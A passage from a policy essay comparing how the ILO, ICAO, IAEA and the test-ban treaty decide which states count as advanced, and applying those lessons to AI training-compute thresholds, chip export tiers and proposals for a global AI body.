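This example calls for some caution, though, because the League Council was hardly disinterested. Its four permanent members, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, all had places among the eight. Britain also governed India, and the decision raised the British Empire's share of the eight from one to three. Because the United States had not taken up its place, only one sitting member of the eight had to give up its own. The four powers were in no danger of losing their seats, which probably made it easier for them to be fair to India.

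The ILO's later history is less encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union joined in 1934 and soon took two of the eight reserved seats, so other countries lost theirs. In 1946 the members amended the constitution to let the Governing Body decide the list. An impartial committee must examine the question first, and a member may appeal to the full conference. The number of reserved seats rose to ten in 1954, and Brazil later took a seat that Canada had held. The list has hardly changed since about 1980, although South Korea's factories now produce more than those of several countries on it. The procedure for challenging the list is much better than the IAEA's, but members have rarely used it.

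One reason the list has stayed fixed may be that members have less reason to fight over it while a 1986 amendment to abolish the reserved seats is pending. The amendment requires acceptance by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten that would lose their reserved seats. By the mid-2020s total acceptances were close to two-thirds, but only two of the ten had accepted, Italy and India, whose complaint had opened the list in 1922. The other eight can block the amendment by doing nothing.

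### Aviation and nuclear testing

In the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), all member states choose the Council. Each has one vote in the Assembly, which elects 36 Council members every three years by secret ballot. The organisation's founding convention requires adequate representation for three groups, the first being states "of chief importance in air transport". States stand for election in one of these groups.

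The list does change at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). China moved from the second category of Council seats to the first in 2004, after its airlines had grown. Russia had sat on the Council since the 1970s, but it failed to win enough votes in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and again in 2025. The IAEA Board kept Russia on its list throughout, despite the European Union's protests. The difference comes mostly from who decides, because Russia's position in aviation was no weaker than usual for a very large country when the ICAO Assembly first rejected it, and its position in nuclear technology was very strong. A few dozen governments decide at the IAEA, and some of them are friendly to Russia, whereas the ICAO Assembly votes in secret and no government has to explain its choice.

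But the Assembly's choices do not closely track air traffic either. In 2022 South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which have some of the world's busiest international airlines, won seats in the third category, which is meant for geographical balance. India sat in the second. The first category went to ten countries that would have been unsurprising choices several decades earlier, among them Britain, France, Canada, Australia and Brazil. Elections let a majority remove a state it disapproves of, but they are less reliable at bringing in states that have become more advanced, perhaps because candidates prefer a safe seat in a lower category to a contest in a higher one.

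The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives no one the job of judging which states are advanced. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The negotiators chose them in 1996 by a clear test. Each state had to have taken part in that year's Geneva disarmament conference and to appear in the IAEA's published tables of countries with power or research reactors. The treaty can be amended only after it enters into force, so nobody can change the list until all 44 have ratified.

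A precise definition has therefore produced the most rigid list. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates have since opened nuclear power stations, but the treaty can enter into force without them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on the list because of a research reactor that has been idle for about twenty years. Kazakhstan was running a power reactor in 1996 but had no part in the conference, so it is not on the list. Eight of the 44 states have not ratified the treaty and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and any one of these nine can keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone. India had argued its way onto the ILO's list, but it objected strongly to being on this one, because the treaty made India's consent a condition of entry into force without India having asked for that.

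The test ban treaty is an imperfect comparison, because its drafters meant the list to include the states that could build a bomb in 1996 and did not intend to update it. Still, it shows that a list based on clear criteria stays as fixed as one based on a date, like the NPT's, if nobody applies the criteria again.

### How far the comparisons go

The clearest cases of a state losing its place under a capability test are Switzerland in 1922, South Africa in 1977 and Russia in 2022. In all three, the states making the decision were mostly safe themselves, because they either had secure seats or had none to lose. That supports the view that it matters who applies the test. But South Africa and Russia lost their places because other governments objected to their conduct. The ILO is the only body where states lost places on a comparison of industrial importance. Switzerland was the first, followed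 by the states that made way for the United States and the Soviet Union, and later by Canada.

The claim that a different judge would make the IAEA's list follow technology more closely therefore rests on one organisation, and mostly on a decision that an outside judge made more than a century ago, when a vacancy made it easier. The ILO and ICAO also differ from the IAEA in size, purpose and the kind of industry they rank, and any of these differences might explain some of the movement in their lists. Industrial output and air traffic, for example, can grow much faster than a nuclear industry. The League Council revised a list under wording as vague as the IAEA's, which is enough to reject the strongest form of the first explanation, but these cases are not enough to predict what an outside judge would do at the IAEA.

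An improvement would probably need both a published comparison and a complaint procedure. With the indicators alone, Sweden would still have been arguing about weights with the governments that benefited from them. A complaint procedure without agreed indicators would have encouraged governments to vote for their friends. The Board could introduce both without amending the Statute. It has had a usable list of indicators since 1997, and it could announce which ten members it considers most advanced and give its reasons. It could also ask a panel from states with no claim to a designated seat to examine any challenge.

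## Would AI compute thresholds fix an early lead in the same way?

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now identify the most advanced systems by their training compute. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal values using many examples, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models, have generally needed the most. Several governments have therefore set FLOP thresholds and attached legal consequences to crossing them. Any developer can cross a threshold at any time, just as any State could have met the undated definition of a nuclear-weapon State that the NPT's drafters decided against, but so far crossing one has brought only duties.

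### Lines that impose duties

The European Union set the lowest threshold. *Article 51* of its AI Act, on the European Commission's website, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects providers to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training on this scale takes so much planning. The main attraction of compute as a test is that a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do.

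A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities do not justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. *Recital 111* (European Commission), part of the Act's preamble, calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

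California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act will use the same compute and revenue tests when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Its original version defined large developers by their spending on compute rather than their revenue (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

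The United States had a national compute threshold for fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

| Rule | Line | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, open to challenge | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
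| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The state legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The state legislature; the financial regulator writes detailed rules |
| US executive order, 2023–25 | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department |

Companies above these thresholds do not vote on where they are set, whereas designated members of the IAEA Board help choose the next list. The companies do lobby, but because the laws impose burdens, they have pushed to be left out, while the uranium producers of 1956 pushed to be included. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's authors responded to opposition by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead required the state's technology department to report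 annually with recommendations. California's threshold can therefore become outdated if the legislature is busy, which is a milder form of the problem with the 1967 date. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects the law's reach to widen over time, since more models will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Duties can still favour the companies that came first. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, have argued that rules of this kind would mainly protect the present leaders from competition. Both men had commercial reasons to say so, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety plan. Their argument is more persuasive when applied to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a private body that OpenAI, Google and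 Anthropic are setting up, though the three have not yet agreed on its main questions. If legislators later adopted its standards, three early leaders would have written the rules for later companies, much as twelve governments wrote the IAEA Statute.

### Tiers of countries

The nearest any government has come to ranking countries in AI was an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it also required one to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights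 are the internal values that make up a trained model, and the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

Exceptions to the licence rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could import chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, among them China and Russia, could expect refusal. Every other country faced a limit of roughly 50,000 high-end chips for 2025 to 2027, which its government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. A company from the top tier could apply for general permission to build data centres abroad, but it had to keep three quarters of its computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

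A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100-type chips into one training run for three months, at about a third of their peak speed, would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would have been enough for a leading model at the beginning of 2025. By the end of 2027, it would very likely have been about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest run, if compute had kept growing at its recent rate. The limit would have held the middle tier to roughly the level the leaders had reached when the rule appeared, apart from chips that approved foreign companies installed there.

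Washington assigned countries to tiers by alignment and reliable export controls, not by technological advancement, and it alone could promote a country. Eight of the IAEA's thirteen designated members would have been on the favoured side of the rule: the United States itself, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Brazil, India and South Africa were in the middle tier. China was in the bottom tier, although its AI industry was second only to America's. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, were not.

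Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, 120 days after publication, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. A government can withdraw a list it wrote by regulation, but the 1967 date has lasted because no country can change it alone.

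Washington still controls the chips, so it can affect other countries' positions. In November 2026 it further restricted China's access to them, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Days later Trump announced penalties for companies that build data centres outside the United States (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). No designated member of the 1957 Board had this much control over how fast the others could advance.

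### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile given each other a standing that no rule defines. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House prefers Trump's phrase "super intelligence". Researchers told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the channel could work, the two governments would need domestic reporting rules and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, which would again be a threshold for a duty.

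The November meeting in Shenzhen added an agreement that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. Trump also said that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. The phrase suggests how they might set rules for other countries without a formal claim to do so, because two governments that agree on a text can present it to everyone else as the only one available. The American and Soviet co-chairmen in Geneva had no formal claim to decide who counted as a nuclear-weapon State either, but their identical drafts of 1967 supplied the definition.

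There are good reasons to doubt this will happen soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks "some kind of arms control treaty" for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In 1967, by contrast, Moscow and Washington both had large nuclear arsenals and wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. China would have little reason to accept a threshold that confirmed an American lead. Its companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which would make it harder to keep advanced AI among a few states.

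### Who would sit on a world AI body?

People in the AI industry often cite the IAEA when discussing AI governance. OpenAI's leaders did so in May 2023, when they proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would have covered any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said that the United States could use its lead to build a global mechanism and have other countries, "including China, potentially participate" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA again, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

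A more specific plan followed on 21 September. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes common technical standards for frontier models that would draw on the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. An American government centre and national industry bodies would run the work. The standards would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to adopt them. The list leaves out China but includes Kenya, which is there because it set up an institute and could not have qualified by computing power.

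In October Altman told employees about three ways the development of very powerful AI might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was a body like the IAEA. Another, which he named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would bring the main laboratories into a consortium that supplied models to participating nations. In the third, one company would become strong enough to shut down everyone else's computing. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says that Altman favours the IAEA path, though Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has not yet chosen a position.

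Governments have proposals too. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye asked for a UN convention, Singapore for a framework convention, and Germany for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Other proposals would ban everyone from building the most dangerous systems. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another warning. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²².

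| Proposal | Who would hold seats or exemptions | How the list could change |
|---|---|---|
| A body like the IAEA (OpenAI) | Open, possibly including China | Open |
| Common standards (OpenAI, September 2026) | No exemptions; the United States leads, with ten countries' institutes | No stated rule; any government may adopt the standards |
| One consortium of laboratories | The laboratories build the models, and participating nations receive them | By admission to the consortium |
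| A UN or framework convention | Presumably all parties on equal terms | By joining the convention |
| A ban on large training runs (2025 draft) | Nobody has an exemption, but the United States and China lead the coalition | No route to an exemption |

The ban differs most from the NPT because it would bind the leading states as tightly as the rest. This would address India's old complaint that the NPT is discriminatory, but it would require the leaders to give up much more than the NPT required of the five nuclear-weapon states. The consortium is the most likely to create lasting differences in rank. The countries that hosted the laboratories would control the supply, everyone else would depend on it, and a new laboratory outside the consortium might have no legal way to start.

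Supporters of "an IAEA for AI" usually want the inspectors, but the IAEA also has a Board, and the proposal leaves open the main question of how its governors would be chosen. The states with the most computing power could make the argument that Italy made in 1969 for leading nuclear states. They would have more justification than the nuclear suppliers had, because an AI inspectorate would depend heavily on the few countries that design and manufacture the chips.

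### How chips differ from fissile material

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI chips can be detected, counted and withheld from buyers, and that very few companies can make them. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so inspectors could find the site more easily than a small enrichment plant. SiliconANGLE adds, in favour of Altman's model, that the IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building weapons. Rivals do not need to trust each other to support inspections. Robinson and Üzümcü, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), take encouragement from a wider range of cases, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

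Regroup Playbook disagrees with the comparison because the IAEA polices scarce physical materials and state-run plants, while anyone can copy AI software, modify it and send it across borders. People already use AI in daily life, and experts still disagree about whether and when it would become catastrophic, whereas people already knew in 1957 what a nuclear weapon could do.

Private companies have run reactors for decades, which weakens the objection about ownership. The IAEA makes agreements with states, and the states impose the duties on their companies. Ownership causes more trouble when the body has to allocate seats. If an American company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates on chips from Taiwan, all three governments could claim the advancement, and the British government might too if most of the engineers worked in London.

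A more serious difference is how fast the technology changes. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For decades it has set this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Compute figures go out of date much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. A plutonium stockpile from 1967 is still usable, but the best chips of 2020 are already poorly suited to training a frontier model. An early leader in AI therefore has to keep spending or it will fall behind, whatever its legal status.

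Training a large model takes rare equipment, but a trained model, unlike a chip, is easy to copy onto a storage drive. Safeguards on chips could therefore limit who trains large models but would do little about a model whose weights someone has published or stolen. For this reason, a rule about developers' duties suits AI better than a rule about which countries may possess the technology.

Regroup Playbook favours copying the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. At the Chicago conference of 1944, the United States, which was ahead in aircraft production, wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They left most of that dispute to bilateral deals and agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. An AI body on this model would set safety standards and leave export controls and access to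 chips to others. This division is sensible, and it would keep the body from ruling on who may catch up. But states could still be ranked. The organisation's Council has a category for the leading aviation states, and an AI version might acquire one too. The chemical weapons ban is a neater precedent. The organisation that enforces it, which Üzümcü used to run, reserves some council seats in each region for the states with the most significant chemical industries. Under the treaty, this is judged by internationally published data, and the regional groups propose the members.

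### One line under three rules

A line at 10²⁶ FLOP can be used in a cut-off rule, a ranking rule or a threshold rule, and an invented case shows how much the results differ. Suppose that at the start of 2026, the largest training run in State A has just passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest in B used a fifth of that, and the largest in C and D each used one twenty-fifth. A, B and C increase their largest run fivefold every year, while D has a fixed budget and never increases its run. The table gives each state's largest run in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, so 1 is the line. The last row gives the compute needed to match A's first model if better algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year and everybody learns of them.

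| Start of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| State B | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| State C | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| State D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Needed to match A's first model | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.037 |

Under a cut-off rule, a state gets standing if one of its developers trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2026. Only A qualifies. B crosses the threshold a year later and C a year after that, so neither ever gets standing, even though by 2029 B's largest training run is 25 times the size of the one that qualified A. A keeps its standing even if it closes its laboratories.

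A threshold rule covers anyone who passes 10²⁶ operations, whenever they do so. A enters at once, B in 2027 and C in 2028. No one leaves unless legislators raise the threshold, which otherwise equals one twenty-fifth of the largest run after two years. Governments may not mind that the group keeps growing if crossing the threshold brings duties. But if it brings a seat or an exemption, the rule has the fault that the NPT avoided by closing its list, because it rewards whatever it measures. Compute may even be a worse criterion than a nuclear test, which requires a working device. A government could use 10²⁶ operations on a badly designed model, or on no useful model at all, and still qualify.

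The ranking rule gives standing to the ten states with the most compute, and the ten name their successors each year. All four states in the table might easily be among them, so the rule matters most at the bottom of the list. Suppose that at the start of 2026 the tenth state has 100,000 advanced chips and doubles its stock every year, while the eleventh has 50,000 and triples it. The tenth still leads by 200,000 to 150,000 at the start of 2027, but a year later the eleventh leads by 450,000 to 400,000. If an outside panel counted chips, the two would change places in 2028. If the sitting ten decide, they may keep the tenth state by finding that some of the eleventh's chips are out of date or that the tenth's planned data centres should count. They might also add an eleventh place, as the IAEA lengthened its own list for China.

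Falling compute requirements do not change the ranking, because a better algorithm makes every state's chips more productive, but the ranking becomes a poorer guide to what each state can do. They also let some states escape the threshold rule. By 2029, D can match the model that brought A under the rule in 2026 without ever having come near the line. B, which keeps growing, can match that model by about August 2026, five months before it crosses the line. Over time, a fixed line becomes too broad for a law aimed at the leaders, because it falls relative to the frontier and catches developers who are no longer near the lead, but too narrow for a law aimed at dangerous abilities, because more capable models remain below it.

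How cheaper training affects the cut-off rule depends on the privilege. If A's status gives it a permanent vote, A keeps that vote, as France and China have kept their status under the NPT. If the status gives A the sole right to train models above 10²⁶, the right soon loses most of its value, because D can reach A's 2026 capability without breaking the rule. To keep its advantage, A would have to persuade the others to accept a limit that fell by two-thirds every year and to stop improving their algorithms. The draft ban of 2025 restricts research into more efficient training, partly for this reason. The NPT's drafters did not face this problem, because the treaty's ban covers every nuclear explosive, however little material it contains.

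Real estimates make the cut-off look even more arbitrary. One of the highest Epoch has published is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had probably passed 10²⁶ earlier that year, and Google and Anthropic may have done so too. All four companies are American, and Epoch's estimates for Chinese models of the time were lower. The list of 1 January 2026 would therefore very probably have had one member, the United States, though Britain might have had a claim through Google DeepMind's London laboratory. No model released before 2025 is known to have passed 10²⁶, so a date one year earlier would probably have left the list empty. The exact date mattered much less for the NPT's list. A line at 10²⁵ would probably have added China and France.

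Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion, but they have to infer training compute from chip counts, running times and company statements. Epoch has published no estimates for the closed models of 2026. If the trend held, the largest runs by the middle of that year would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25 times California's threshold, but a trend is poor evidence in a dispute over status. A company could also claim years later that an unannounced run had crossed the threshold in time. Shaker raised the same possibility about a secret nuclear test. That possibility was remote, but companies routinely train models without disclosing the runs.

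Legislators could replace a fixed compute threshold, which goes out of date, with a relative one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold. A test covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Developers would drop out as the frontier moved on, whereas neither nuclear rule has removed a state on technical grounds. But a small developer whose efficient model had dangerous abilities would drop out too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for national rules based on capability, which would cover such a developer. Measuring capability takes judgement, though, and the results would depend a good deal on who ran the tests.
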